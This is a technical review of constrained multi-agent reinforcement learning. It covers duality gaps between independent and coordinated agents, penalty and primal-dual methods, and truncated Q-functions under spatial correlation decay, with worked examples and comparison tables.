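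*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) builds this step into its algorithm, CSTRL. The algorithm handles a single learner, combines several cumulative rewards through a smooth nonlinear function, and limits cumulative or single-step costs. It uses optimistic estimates of rewards and pessimistic estimates of costs, so with high probability every policy it executes during learning is safe. Because the costs are linear in the occupancy measure, the average of safe measures is also safe.

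This stronger guarantee requires the learner to start with a policy that strictly satisfies the constraints and to know that policy's constraint costs. If it knows the policy but not its costs, Li and colleagues show how to estimate them safely. If it knows neither, it violates the constraints at first, but the total violation does not grow with the number of episodes. CSTRL also needs explicit occupancy measures over finitely many states and actions, so it cannot handle the large problems for which PDPG uses a neural network.

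### A guarantee for the last policy

Wolf and colleagues avoid the multiplier altogether. Their method, PGP, maximises

f(λ) − β · ( max{0, −g(λ)} )²

by gradient steps, with a fixed weight β. The penalty acts like a multiplier of 2β times the current violation. It responds at once when the violation changes, whereas a Lagrange multiplier accumulates past violations, so one source of oscillation disappears.

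A quadratic penalty leaves some constraint violation, here roughly μ*/(2β). In the entropy example, the violation is about 0.033 nats for β = 10 and 0.0036 for β = 100. PGP therefore sets β proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the tolerated error.

For maximum-entropy exploration with a convex constraint, Wolf and colleagues prove that the final policy's expected reward is within ε of the optimum and its expected violation is at most ε. The violation bound counts only positive violations, so slack in one training run cannot offset violation in another. The proof assumes that a finite multiplier exists with zero duality gap, which is a weaker assumption than Slater's condition. It also assumes the local correspondence between policies and occupancy measures that PDPG requires.

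The bound on the number of sampled runs is of order ε⁻⁶, up to logarithmic factors. For ε = 0.01, that is 10¹² runs, ignoring constants. Wolf and colleagues consider the bound conservative, and their experiments used far less data. The table gives the share of late training checkpoints whose constraint violation stayed below a tolerance. In the second task, a cart has to swing up a pole without leaving a permitted stretch of track.

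| Task | Method | Violation at most 0.1 | Violation at most 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, last 1,000 epochs | PGP | 97.2% | 92.4% |
| Grid world, last 1,000 epochs | PDPG | 65.3% | 51.0% |
| Cart and pole, last 500 epochs | PGP | 96.9% | 94.5% |
| Cart and pole, last 500 epochs | PDPG | 70.0% | 53.3% |

PDPG's figures of 51% and 53% under the stricter tolerance are consistent with policies that swing symmetrically around a limit. The cart-and-pole task has continuous states, so the theory does not cover it. An overly large β slowed training but did little harm to the final result in either task. On the grid, convergence took about 3,500 epochs with β = 0.1 and 10,000 with β = 100.

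The single-learner guarantees compare as follows:

| Method | Guarantee applies to | Shortfall in reward | Violation | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDPG | Average over T iterations | O(T^(−1/3)) | O(T^(−1/3)) | Exact gradients, Slater |
| PDPG-0 | Average over T iterations | O(T^(−1/3)) | 0 for large T | Exact gradients, Slater |
| CSTRL | Every executed policy (violation), returned policy (reward) | O(T^(−1/2)) | 0 with high probability | Linear cost constraints, a known safe policy |
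| PGP | Last policy, in expectation | ε | ε | About ε⁻⁶ runs, zero gap with a finite multiplier |

### What several agents break

All these results rely on mixing occupancy measures. For a team whose members act independently, a mixture of two achievable measures is often not achievable, as the left-right example showed. Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, state the missing condition as an equation. An occupancy measure belongs to a product policy exactly when, for every state s, joint action a and agent i,

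λ(s,a) · λ(s) = λ(s,aᵢ) · λ(s,a₋ᵢ).

Here λ(s) sums over all joint actions, λ(s,aᵢ) sums over the other agents' actions, and λ(s,a₋ᵢ) sums over agent i's actions. These quadratic equations turn the linear program for a CMDP into a non-convex problem for which no polynomial-time algorithm is known.

Neither constraints nor multiple agents make the problem hard on their own. A single constrained agent only needs to solve the linear program, and a cooperative team without constraints has a deterministic optimal policy, which is automatically a product policy.

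A small example shows the size of the gap. Two agents each choose 0 or 1 at every step, and there is only one state. The team earns 1 if both choose 1 and pays a cost of 1 if at least one of them does. The expected cost per step may be at most 1/2. If the agents choose 1 independently with probabilities p and q, the reward is pq and the cost is p + q − pq. For a given reward, the cost is lowest when p = q, so the best choice satisfies

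2p − p² = 1/2, which gives p = 1 − 1/√2 ≈ 0.293.

The reward is p² ≈ 0.086 per step. The agents rarely choose 1 at the same time, and they incur a penalty whenever only one of them does.

For the dual value, fix a price μ. The Lagrangian pq − μ(p + q − pq − 1/2) is linear in p for fixed q and linear in q for fixed p, so a deterministic pair of actions maximises it. If both choose 0, it equals μ/2. If both choose 1, it equals 1 − μ/2. If only one chooses 1, it equals −μ/2, which is never better. Hence

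D(μ) = max{ μ/2, 1 − μ/2 },

with a minimum of 0.5 at μ = 1. The duality gap is 0.5 − 0.086 = 0.414, although Slater's condition holds comfortably, because two agents that always choose 0 incur no cost at all.

The dual value is the reward of a team that can coordinate. The next table uses γ = 0.9 and gives discounted averages per step.

| What the agents share | Policy | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
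| Nothing | Each chooses 1 with probability 0.293 | 0.500 | 0.086 |
| A view of the last joint action | Alternate between both 0 and both 1, starting with 0 | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| A clock | Both choose 1 on the first six steps and on the twelfth | 0.4999 | 0.4999 |
| One coin toss at the start | Both always choose 1 after heads, 0 after tails | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Adding suitable later steps to the clock policy brings it as close to 0.5 as desired. The second row matters in practice because many environments have a state that all agents can see, and the agents can coordinate by using a policy that depends on it. The gap in a real system may therefore be much smaller than in a problem with a single state.

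Chen and colleagues' proof shows why the dual value equals the coordinated optimum in general. When the multipliers are fixed, the team's problem is unconstrained, so a deterministic product policy does as well as any joint policy. The dual value is therefore the same with or without shared randomness. With shared randomness, the problem is an ordinary CMDP and has no duality gap. The gap for independent agents is thus the reward they lose because they cannot randomise together, and it is positive exactly when no optimal joint policy is a product policy. Chen and colleagues construct an example with a gap of 3/4 and note that Alatur and colleagues had found a similar gap in games where each agent has its own interests.

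In *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents*, Khan and Subramanian (2023) claim instead that the gap is zero for agents that randomise independently, if policies can depend on time and on each agent's own history. Letting policies depend on time does close the gap in the two-agent example when γ = 0.9. But when γ = 0.1, the first step carries 90% of the weight, and no schedule of later steps can compensate for it. The best independent policies then achieve about 0.16, while the dual value remains 0.5, which contradicts the theorem. The proof appears to fail because it applies a minimax theorem that requires a convex set to the set of distributions that factorise across agents. That set is not convex, since a mixture of two such distributions generally does not factorise.

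### Primal-dual learning with a positive gap

In the two-agent example, a primal-dual method that solves each round exactly never finds the policy with p = 0.293. When μ is below 1, both agents choose 1 and exceed the cost limit, and when it is above 1, both choose 0 and get no reward. The average over rounds has a reward of 0.5 and a cost of 0.5, which looks much better than any policy independent agents could carry out. The agents can reproduce this average by jointly drawing one past round and using its policies, but this requires shared randomness. If each agent draws its own round, the reward falls to 0.25 and the cost rises to 0.75.

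Chen and colleagues give bounds for this kind of algorithm when it returns the policy of a randomly drawn round. After T rounds, its expected reward falls short of the best product policy's by at most a term of order 1/√T. The violations, each weighted by the upper limit on its multiplier, add up to at most 2Δ plus a similar term, where Δ is the duality gap. In the two-agent example, the weighted bound allows an average violation of about 0.15 per step, even after unlimited training. Half the rounds exceed the cost limit by 0.5, so the violations alone average 0.25, and the bound can hold only if slack in the other rounds offsets them.

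In the example with the gap of 3/4, Chen and colleagues prove that the primal-dual algorithm generates a policy that violates the constraints in every round, even with exact solutions and exact evaluations, so none of these policies can be deployed on its own without violating the constraints.

In their alternative, which uses no multipliers, the agents check the constraints in random order each round. If they find one that the current policy violates by more than a tolerance, they improve that constraint's value. Otherwise, they improve the reward. At the optimum in the same example, each of the two agents chooses action 0 with probability 1/4, and agents that start reasonably close to this optimum approach it. With a step size of 0.001, both probabilities are within 0.014 of 1/4 after about 51,000 rounds.

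This method also has an error floor, which depends on how far the advantage of a joint action (its gain over the policy's average) differs from the sum of the agents' separate advantages. The difference is zero if the Q-function splits into one term per agent. In the two-agent example above, it can be as large as 1, the full range of the reward, so the bound is uninformative there. Neither method is better in general, since Chen and colleagues also construct a second problem in which the primal-dual algorithm finds the optimum in one round, while the alternative never satisfies the constraint from certain starting points.

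Later work has accepted the gap. *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) cites it as a major difficulty but still uses multipliers. Ying and colleagues' 2023 networked method also searches among product policies, with a separate multiplier for each agent's constraint. Since finding the global optimum is NP-hard in general, the method is designed to find a first-order stationary point, where small changes to the policies no longer improve the Lagrangian.

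## Many agents with private constraints and local information

In the networked problem of Ying and colleagues, n agents sit at the nodes of a graph. Each agent observes its own state and exchanges messages with agents up to κ links away, where κ is the communication radius. Its next state can depend on the states and actions of all the agents:

P(s′|s,a) = P₁(s₁′|s,a) · … · Pₙ(sₙ′|s,a).

The agents follow a product policy, and agent i controls only its own parameters θᵢ. Together they solve

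maximise (1/n) Σᵢ fᵢ(λᵢ) subject to gᵢ(λᵢ) ≥ 0 for every agent i.

Each λᵢ depends on the other agents' policies as well as agent i's own, so the problem does not split into n separate ones. Suppose two agents share a channel, and a packet gets through only if its sender transmits alone. If they transmit independently with probabilities p and q, agent 1 succeeds in a share p(1−q) of the time slots and agent 2 in a share q(1−p). Each must succeed in at least 20% of slots. If agent 2 always transmits, agent 1 cannot meet this requirement, whatever p is. If both use the same probability, it must lie between 0.28 and 0.72. The local state records whether the last packet got through, so these requirements are linear in the occupancy measures, and the coupling does not come from nonlinear utilities.

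A limit on each agent is stricter than the same limit on the agents' average. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies*, simulate 25 transmitters with γ = 0.9, each allowed 3.56 discounted transmissions out of a possible 10. If the limit applied only to the average, eight agents could transmit in every slot while the other 17 shared the remaining nine discounted transmissions. This would be acceptable if the agents shared a power supply, but not if each had its own battery.

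### What local constraints cannot see

Two robots move between a room and a corridor. As in the two-state example, each action chooses the next location, and each robot starts in either place with probability one half, independently of the other. Robot 1 switches location at every step. Robot 2 sees where robot 1 is and follows one of two policies: always go where robot 1 is going, or always go to the other place.

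Under either policy, robot 2 picks its first move at random relative to its own location and then switches at every step. Each robot therefore spends half its time in the corridor, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the same under both policies, so no choice of fᵢ and gᵢ can distinguish them. But with γ = 0.9, the robots make 4.75 discounted visits to the corridor together under the first policy and only 0.25 under the second.

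If the robots spend shares x and y of their discounted time in the corridor, the local measures establish only that the share they spend there together is between max{0, x + y − 1} and min{x, y}. A limit on x and y can therefore rule out meetings only by keeping one robot out of the corridor altogether.

The designer can avoid this by adding a flag to each robot's local state that records whether the two met in the corridor one step earlier. The flag depends only on the previous joint state, so it fits the model. The discounted number of steps with the flag set is 0.9 times the number of joint visits, or about 4.28 and 0.23 in the two cases, so a limit between these values would allow one case and rule out the other. However, the flag makes each robot's state depend strongly on the other robot, which weakens the approximations described below.

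*A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* instead lets costs depend on the joint state, so a collision can have a cost. But its constraints apply only to long-run average costs, taken over all agents, so they cannot express an entropy floor or protect a particular agent.

In *Enabling Safety-Critical Wireless Communications via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), drones with separate Q-networks share constraints such as collision avoidance. Each drone adds a penalty for violations to its own learning target, and the penalty's weight changes after each episode depending on whether the group met the constraints. The drones need no central controller during operation, but in training each one needs information about violations that it may not observe itself.

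### The exact gradient

With one multiplier μᵢ per agent, the Lagrangian is the average of fᵢ(λᵢ) + μᵢgᵢ(λᵢ). Let Qⱼ(s,a) be agent j's shadow Q-function for fⱼ plus μⱼ times its shadow Q-function for gⱼ. The gradient for agent i is then

∇L = 1/(1−γ) · E[ ∇ln πⁱ(aᵢ|s) · (1/n) Σⱼ Qⱼ(s,a) ],

where ∇ is the derivative with respect to θᵢ. Only agent i's own policy appears in the score ∇ln πⁱ, because the logarithm turns the product policy into a sum and the other terms do not contain θᵢ. But the sum over j includes every agent, as it does in DSAC.

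In the transmitter example, suppose agent 1 delivers too few packets. Its multiplier μ₁ rises, and agent 2 should then transmit less often, because agent 1's success rate falls by p per unit increase in q. This effect enters agent 2's gradient only through μ₁ and agent 1's Q-function. Without them, agent 2 would have no incentive to transmit less often for agent 1's benefit.

Each Q-function also depends on the full joint state and action, so it has as many entries as the joint occupancy measure. Ten agents need twenty such functions, one for each agent's objective and one for each agent's constraint.

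### How influence fades with distance

Qu, Wierman and Li (2019), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, found a way around this for teams without constraints. In their main model, an agent's next state depends only on its neighbours' states, its own state and its own action, and its policy reads only its own state. Influence can then travel at most one link per step. A change more than κ links away cannot affect agent i's reward before step κ + 1, by which time discounting has reduced its weight to γ^(κ+1). If rewards lie between 0 and r̄, the change in agent i's Q-function is therefore at most

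r̄ γ^(κ+1) / (1−γ).

Agent i can therefore use a *truncated Q-function*, which depends only on the states and actions of agents within κ links and fixes all others at arbitrary values. Qu and colleagues prove that the resulting actor-critic method approximates a stationary point with an error of order ρ^(κ+1), where ρ ≤ γ. They apply the model to wireless networks, traffic signals and epidemics. In the epidemic example, a healthy node's chance of infection depends on how many of its neighbours are infected and on control measures such as vaccination.

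Discounting alone gives slow decay. At κ = 3, the factor γ^(κ+1) is 0.66 for γ = 0.9 and 0.96 for γ = 0.99. *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (2024) notes that decay can be faster if the influence of past states fades quickly enough. Without discounting, the argument fails, and *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (2020) instead requires a condition that makes the effect of a change in one agent's state fade with distance. More recently, *Causality Meets Locality* (2025) relies on the same decay property and truncated Q-functions.

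Ying and colleagues let distant agents affect each other directly, as radio signals do, so influence has no maximum speed. They assume *spatial correlation decay* instead. Let Mᵢⱼ be the largest change in the distribution of agent i's next state when only agent j's state and action change, measured as the sum of absolute differences in probability. This number is at most 2. With d(i,j) the number of links between agents i and j, the assumption is that for some ω > 0 every agent i satisfies

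Σⱼ e^(ω·d(i,j)) · Mᵢⱼ ≤ χ, with χ < 2/γ.

Because the weights are exponential, Mᵢⱼ must be small when agents i and j are far apart. Changes more than κ links away from agent i therefore alter its Q-function by at most c₀φ₀^κ, where φ₀ = e^(−ω), c₀ = 2γχMᵣ/(2−γχ), and Mᵣ bounds the size of the shadow reward. This bound comes from earlier work by Alfano and Rebeschini.

A long line of agents with two states each shows how tight the bound is. Agent i's next state equals its action with probability 0.9 and otherwise copies the current state of agent i + 1. Then Mᵢⱼ is 1.8 for an agent's effect on itself and 0.2 for its neighbour's effect on it. With ω = 0.5, the weighted sum is 2.13, just below the limit of 2/0.9 ≈ 2.22. Agent 1 receives a reward of 1 for each step it spends in state 1, and every agent chooses the action that matches its own state. The table shows how much agent 1's Q-function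 changes when all agents more than κ links away start in state 1 instead of state 0.

| κ | Exact change | Bound from discounting | Bound from spatial decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.24 | 8.10 | 27.9 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 6.56 | 10.3 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 5.31 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 3.14 | 0.31 |

The exact change is multiplied by 0.47 with each additional link, so a small radius works well here. The spatial bound shrinks only somewhat more slowly, but its constant c₀ is 46. At κ = 3 the bound still exceeds 9, the largest possible change, and it is tighter than the discounting bound only when κ ≥ 5.

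The assumption is also stricter than it looks, because the sum includes the agent's influence on itself. An agent that can fully determine its own next state already contributes 2 to the sum. This leaves 0.22 for all the other agents combined when γ = 0.9, and only 0.02 when γ = 0.99. In the line example, γ = 0.99 would require ω to be below 0.096, and φ₀^κ would not fall to 0.22 until κ = 16, rather than κ = 3.

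The two transmitters break the assumption for any γ of at least 0.5. Either agent's action can determine whether agent 1's packet gets through, so M₁₁ and M₁₂ are both 2 and the sum exceeds 4. The collision flag has the same effect. In Dai and colleagues' simulation, interference from a single neighbour can change with probability 0.8 whether a packet stays in an agent's queue. This adds at least 1.6 to the agent's own 2, so the sum exceeds the limit of 2.22. Decay at rate γ still holds in such systems if each agent reacts only to its own state, but it requires a much larger radius.

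### κ-hop policies

The truncated Q-function limits what an agent must know to learn, but an agent whose policy depends on the global state would still need every agent's state to act. Ying and colleagues therefore restrict the agents to κ-hop policies, in which agent i chooses its action using only the states of agents within κ links.

They bound the loss for policies that already pay little attention to distant agents. Suppose that whenever two joint states agree within κ links of agent i, its action probabilities differ by at most cφ^κ in total. Fixing the distant states at arbitrary values then gives a κ-hop policy, and each local occupancy measure changes by at most

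n c φ^κ / (1−γ)².

With n = 10, c = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 100,000·φ^κ. The entries of λᵢ sum to 100, so two local occupancy measures differ by at most 200, and the bound is informative only when φ^κ is below 0.002. With φ = e^(−0.5), that requires κ to be at least 13, but the agents at the two ends of a ten-agent line are only nine links apart.

The actual loss may be much smaller, because the proof does not use the fact that distant agents may have little effect on λᵢ. It first bounds the change in the joint occupancy measure by adding up the changes in all n policies, and then uses that bound for agent i. However, the result does not cover tasks in which an agent should react strongly to a distant event, such as an alarm at the other end of the network.

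The loss matters for safety as well as reward. If the original policy satisfies gᵢ(λᵢ) ≥ 0 with no slack, even a small change in λᵢ can make the κ-hop version violate the constraint.

### The truncated gradient

The truncated gradient replaces every Qⱼ with its truncated version Q̂ⱼ and drops all agents more than κ links from agent i:

1/(1−γ) · E[ ∇ln πⁱ(aᵢ|s) · (1/n) Σⱼ Q̂ⱼ ], with j within κ links of i.

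Agent j computes Q̂ⱼ from its own neighbourhood and sends agent i only the resulting values. Agent i's gradient therefore reflects conditions up to 2κ links away, although agent i receives messages from at most κ links away.

Dropping the distant agents seems to add a second error, but once their Q-functions are truncated, their terms have an expected value of exactly zero. If agent j is more than κ links from agent i, then Q̂ⱼ does not depend on aᵢ. Given the joint state, the agents also choose their actions independently. The expected product of the score and Q̂ⱼ is therefore the product of their expectations, and the expected score is

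Σₐ πⁱ(a|s) ∇ln πⁱ(a|s) = Σₐ ∇πⁱ(a|s) = ∇1 = 0.

For example, if an agent chooses action 1 with probability p, its score is 1/p for action 1 and −1/(1−p) for action 0. Multiplying each score by the probability of its action gives 1 and −1.

The only remaining error is the difference between Qⱼ and Q̂ⱼ. Each of the n agents contributes at most (1 + μⱼ)c₀φ₀^κ, and the factor 1/n turns the sum into an average. With M_π as a bound on the length of the score, the error in the gradient is at most

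(1 + maxⱼ μⱼ) · M_π · c₀ · φ₀^κ / (1−γ).

This bound grows with the multipliers but not with the number of agents. The approximation can therefore be worst when some agent is far from meeting its constraint. Dai and colleagues cap the multipliers at 50 in their simulation, which would allow an error 51 times as large as with no constraints.

A larger radius reduces the error but makes the Q-functions harder to learn. In the next table, ω = 0.5 and each agent has two states and two actions. The grid also links diagonal neighbours.

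| κ | φ₀^κ | Entries in Q̂ᵢ, line | Entries in Q̂ᵢ, grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 4³ = 64 | 4⁹ ≈ 262,000 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 4⁵ = 1,024 | 4²⁵ ≈ 10¹⁵ |
| 3 | 0.22 | 4⁷ = 16,384 | 4⁴⁹ ≈ 3 × 10²⁹ |

A table is practical at κ = 3 on a line but only at κ = 1 on a grid, and larger local state and action spaces make it impractical even at κ = 1. For example, an inner transmitter in the simulation of Dai and colleagues has four states and five actions, so a table for it and its eight neighbours would need 20⁹ (about 500 billion) entries.

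### When policies carry influence further

The assumption on M limits only how the environment spreads influence. A κ-hop policy can also spread influence, which undermines the claimed error of order φ₀^κ.

The bound c₀φ₀^κ cannot hold for all κ-hop policies. In a counterexample on the same line of agents, agent 1's action copies the state of agent κ + 1, and agent 1 earns a reward of 1 whenever it takes action 1. All other agents always choose action 0. This is a κ-hop policy, and the transitions still satisfy the assumption with ω = 0.5. Agent κ + 2 is outside agent 1's radius, but its state passes to agent κ + 1 with probability 0.1, and agent 1 reacts to it at once. Changing that state changes agent 1's Q-function by 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, however large κ is, while the bound falls to 0.07 at κ = 13 and tends to zero as κ grows.

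The result therefore needs a further restriction on the policies. One candidate is the condition from the previous bound, that an agent reacts less to agents that are farther away. Another is to keep the policies' observation radius fixed and increase only the radius of the Q-functions.

Dai and colleagues take the second approach. Their agents react to others within κ_p links, while a separate radius κ sets the truncation. Their gradient error is proportional to γ raised to the power (κ+1)/κ_p, with the exponent rounded up, because influence can spread κ_p links per step through the policies. With γ = 0.9 and κ = 5, this factor is 0.53 for κ_p = 1 and 0.73 for κ_p = 2. If κ_p equals κ, the exponent stays at 2 however large the radius becomes.

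### What other distributed methods require

Dai and colleagues' method keeps one constraint per agent but allows only cumulative rewards. An agent's policy can also depend on its neighbours' policy parameters, so the gradient must account for how agent i's parameters change other agents' behaviour. Agent i therefore needs states and actions from up to 2κ_p links away and rewards from up to κ + 2κ_p links away. It estimates the Q-function by adding up rewards along a sampled run, which avoids the large tables.

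Dai and colleagues object that the earlier method, by Ying and colleagues, requires every agent to know all the multipliers, which could reveal private information. The exact gradient does require this, but in the algorithm an agent shares its multiplier only within κ links. In Dai and colleagues' own method, agents exchange parameters and multipliers only with immediate neighbours, but each agent keeps estimates for the whole network. Dai and colleagues prove that these estimates converge to the true values, so every agent eventually learns every other agent's multiplier and policy. They leave formal privacy protection to future work.

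In Dai and colleagues' simulation of 25 transmitters, their method earned more reward over 16 random seeds than Ying and colleagues' method and MAPPO-Lagrangian. All three methods started over the transmission budget, and the new method was the first to get within it. Dai and colleagues attribute the higher reward to the coupled policies. But each agent's policy in the test depends only on its own state, with preferences that combine its own parameters (weight 0.9) and its neighbours' average (weight 0.1). An independent agent could represent any such policy with suitable parameters, so the advantage must come from how the agents learn. The test also provides little evidence about local information, because with κ = κ_p = 1 the nine inner agents receive rewards from the whole network.

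*A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* makes no assumption about distance. Every agent observes the global state and the joint action but knows only its own costs. Because the constraints apply to the whole team, all agents need the same multipliers. Each agent keeps its own estimates of the multipliers, and the paper proves that these estimates converge to common values. The method suits a small team with shared information better than a large network.

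| Method | Constraints | States and actions an agent needs | Multipliers an agent uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | One general utility per agent | Within κ links | Those within κ links |
| Dai and colleagues | One cumulative reward per agent | Within 2κ_p links | Estimates for the whole network |
| *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* | Average costs shared by the team | All | Its own estimates of the shared multipliers |

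The paper also notes that estimating local occupancy measures, as Ying and colleagues do, is still difficult when the state-action space is large. Truncation reduces the number of agents in each calculation, but not the number of states each agent has.

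## The primal-dual actor-critic algorithm and its convergence guarantee

Ying and colleagues combine shadow rewards, truncated Q-functions and one multiplier per agent in their Algorithm 1. This *actor-critic* method alternates between evaluating the current policies (the critic) and improving them (the actor). The designer chooses the communication radius κ, the number B and length H of the sampled runs, a step size η_θ for the policies, and a step size η and a cap μ̄ for the multipliers.

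### One iteration, line by line

The table uses the line numbers from the paper's listing. An agent's "neighbours" are all agents within κ links of it, and it sends messages only to them.

| Line | What agent i uses | What agent i obtains | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The current policies | B runs of H steps, recorded for its neighbourhood | States and actions at every step |
| 4 | Its own visits in those runs | Estimated occupancy measure λ̂ᵢ | None |
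| 5 | λ̂ᵢ | Constraint value gᵢ(λ̂ᵢ) and two shadow rewards | None |
| 6 | Its shadow rewards and a further run | Truncated Q-functions for fᵢ and gᵢ | States and actions at every step |
| 7 | gᵢ(λ̂ᵢ) | New multiplier μᵢ | None |
| 8 | Its neighbours' multipliers and Q-values | Estimated policy gradient | μᵢ and Q-values along the runs |
| 9 | The estimated gradient | New policy parameters θᵢ | None |

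In line 3, an agent needs its neighbours' states to choose its actions because it follows a κ-hop policy. Lines 4 and 5 follow the single-agent procedure. The agent estimates its local occupancy measure from its own discounted visits, then computes the constraint value and both shadow rewards from that estimate.

Line 6 estimates the Q-functions while the policies stay fixed. Ying and colleagues suggest *temporal-difference learning*, although any method that respects the communication radius would do. The agents start a new run from a uniformly random state. Each keeps a table with one entry for every combination x of states and actions in its neighbourhood. When the neighbourhood moves from x to x′, agent i corrects the entry for x:

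Q̂ᵢ(x) ← Q̂ᵢ(x) + α · [ rᵢ + γ Q̂ᵢ(x′) − Q̂ᵢ(x) ],

where rᵢ is its own shadow reward and α is a step size. For example, let the old entry be 4, the reward 1 and the entry for x′ 5. With γ = 0.9, the reward and the discounted next entry add up to 5.5, so α = 0.1 moves the old entry to 4.15. The agents finish this evaluation before they change their policies. The critic in DSAC, by contrast, takes one step per iteration and lags behind.

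In line 8, agent i estimates the truncated gradient from the runs sampled in line 3. With 10,000 runs of 44 steps, every agent sends 880,000 Q-values per iteration, two for each step. The gradient formula uses only their weighted sum, which is the agent's objective Q-value plus its multiplier times its constraint Q-value. An agent could therefore send this sum instead of both Q-values, without sharing its multiplier. This change to Algorithm 1 would halve the number of values sent and partly address the privacy objection of Dai and colleagues.

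Line 9 is an ordinary gradient step. If it takes θᵢ outside the allowed set, the agent uses the nearest allowed point.

### A multiplier without memory

The unusual step is line 7. The standard rule changes the old multiplier by an amount proportional to the constraint value. Ying and colleagues instead choose the multipliers that minimise

L(θ, μ) + (1/(2η)) · ‖μ‖², with every μᵢ between 0 and μ̄.

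Agent i's part of this expression is μᵢgᵢ/n + μᵢ²/(2η). Its derivative is zero at μᵢ = −ηgᵢ/n, and so

μᵢ ← clip( −η gᵢ/n, 0, μ̄ ),

where "clip" moves a value outside the interval from 0 to μ̄ to the nearer end. The old multiplier does not appear. A long history of violations has no effect once the constraint holds, and the initial multipliers, which the listing includes among the inputs, are never used.

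Ying and colleagues do not describe this rule as a penalty, but a short calculation shows that it is one. Let vᵢ = max{0, −gᵢ} be agent i's violation. Below the cap, μᵢ = ηvᵢ/n. Since the gradient of gᵢ is minus the gradient of vᵢ wherever the constraint is violated, the policy step follows

∇F + (1/n) Σᵢ μᵢ∇gᵢ = ∇F − (η/n²) Σᵢ vᵢ∇vᵢ = ∇[ F − (η/(2n²)) Σᵢ vᵢ² ],

where F is the average of the agents' objectives. The policies therefore climb a single function, the objective minus a quadratic penalty. For violations above nμ̄/η, the multiplier stays at μ̄ and the penalty grows linearly. With one agent and an inactive cap, this is the penalty in Wolf and colleagues' PGP, with weight β = η/2.

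Like any quadratic penalty, this one leaves some violation. If the constraint needs a positive multiplier to hold the policy in place, the policy comes to rest at a violation of

vᵢ = nμᵢ/η.

In the two-state example, the objective is d(1) and the entropy floor is 0.5 nats. The resting points follow from the condition 1 = μ · ln(d(1)/d(0)) with μ = η(0.5 − H(d)):

| η | d(1) at rest | Multiplier | Entropy | Violation |
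|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.060 |
| 100 | 0.805 | 0.70 | 0.493 | 0.007 |
| 1,000 | 0.801 | 0.72 | 0.499 | 0.0007 |

With η = 1, the penalty is too weak to have any effect, and the agent always chooses action 1. A multiplier that accumulates instead keeps rising as long as any violation remains, so for any step size it can settle only at 0.721, where the violation is zero.

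The factor 1/n weakens the penalty in larger teams. Ten separate copies of this example with η = 100 would each behave like one agent with η = 10, and each would violate its floor by 0.06. To keep the violation constant, the designer must raise η in proportion to the number of agents.

### What the penalty gains

The memoryless rule also removes a cause of oscillation. In the earlier example with a cap of 7 discounted visits to state 1, exact optimisation with an accumulating multiplier makes the agent jump between 9.5 and 0.5 visits. With the memoryless rule, the objective for x > 7 visits is x − (η/2)(x − 7)², which is largest at x = 7 + 1/η. With η = 10, the agent settles on a single randomised policy with 7.1 visits.

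More surprisingly, the rule can work despite a duality gap. In the earlier two-agent example, the team earns 1 if both agents choose 1 and incurs a cost of 1 if at least one does, with the expected cost limited to 0.5. The best independent policies choose 1 with probability 0.293, but an exactly solved primal-dual method never finds them. When the cost limit is treated as a single constraint, without the factor 1/n, and η = 100 and μ̄ = 10, small gradient steps move both agents from a probability of 0.5 to about 0.296, at an expected cost of 0.504. A positive duality gap means that no fixed multiplier makes the constrained optimum a global maximum of the Lagrangian. Here the multiplier varies with the violation, which adds curvature that makes the optimum a local maximum of the penalised objective.

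A designer could also reduce the remaining violation without a larger η. Ying and colleagues note that the squared distance to any fixed point μ⁰ in the box can replace the term ‖μ‖². The update then becomes clip(μ⁰ᵢ − ηgᵢ/n, 0, μ̄), and the remaining violation is n(μᵢ − μ⁰ᵢ)/η, which is small if μ⁰ is close to μ. One way to find such a μ⁰ is to let the policy settle, move μ⁰ to the current multiplier, and repeat. This is the classical augmented Lagrangian method. In the two-state example with η = 10, it lowers the violation from 0.060 to 0.0096 and then to 0.0018. But it makes the update depend on earlier multipliers through the moving μ⁰, and the convergence theorems only allow a fixed one.

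### The two theorems

The theorems measure how far a pair (θ, μ) is from being a first-order stationary point (FOSP). Let X be the largest first-order increase in the Lagrangian that the agents could obtain by moving θ a distance of at most 1 within the allowed set:

X = max ⟨∇_θ L, θ′ − θ⟩ over allowed θ′ with ‖θ′ − θ‖ ≤ 1.

If no boundary is near, X is the length of the gradient. Let Y be the corresponding largest decrease from moving the multipliers inside their box:

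Y = max ⟨∇_μ L, μ − μ′⟩ over μ′ in [0, μ̄]ⁿ with ‖μ′ − μ‖ ≤ 1.

The error measure is Err(θ, μ) = X² + Y², and a pair with Err ≤ ε is an *ε-FOSP*. Both theorems need these assumptions:

- The environment has spatial correlation decay, and every agent follows a κ-hop policy.
- The shadow rewards change at a bounded rate as λᵢ changes.
- The score ∇ln πⁱ is bounded, and the gradients of the utilities with respect to θ change at a bounded rate.
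- Some FOSP has all its multipliers below the cap μ̄.

With exact gradients apart from truncation, the first theorem (4.4 in the paper) takes η of order T^(1/3) and η_θ = 1/(L₁ + 4L₂²η), where L₁ and L₂ bound how fast the policy gradient changes with θ and μ. It states that among T iterations there is some t with

Err(θᵗ, μᵗ⁺¹) = O(T^(−2/3)) + O(φ₀^(2κ)).

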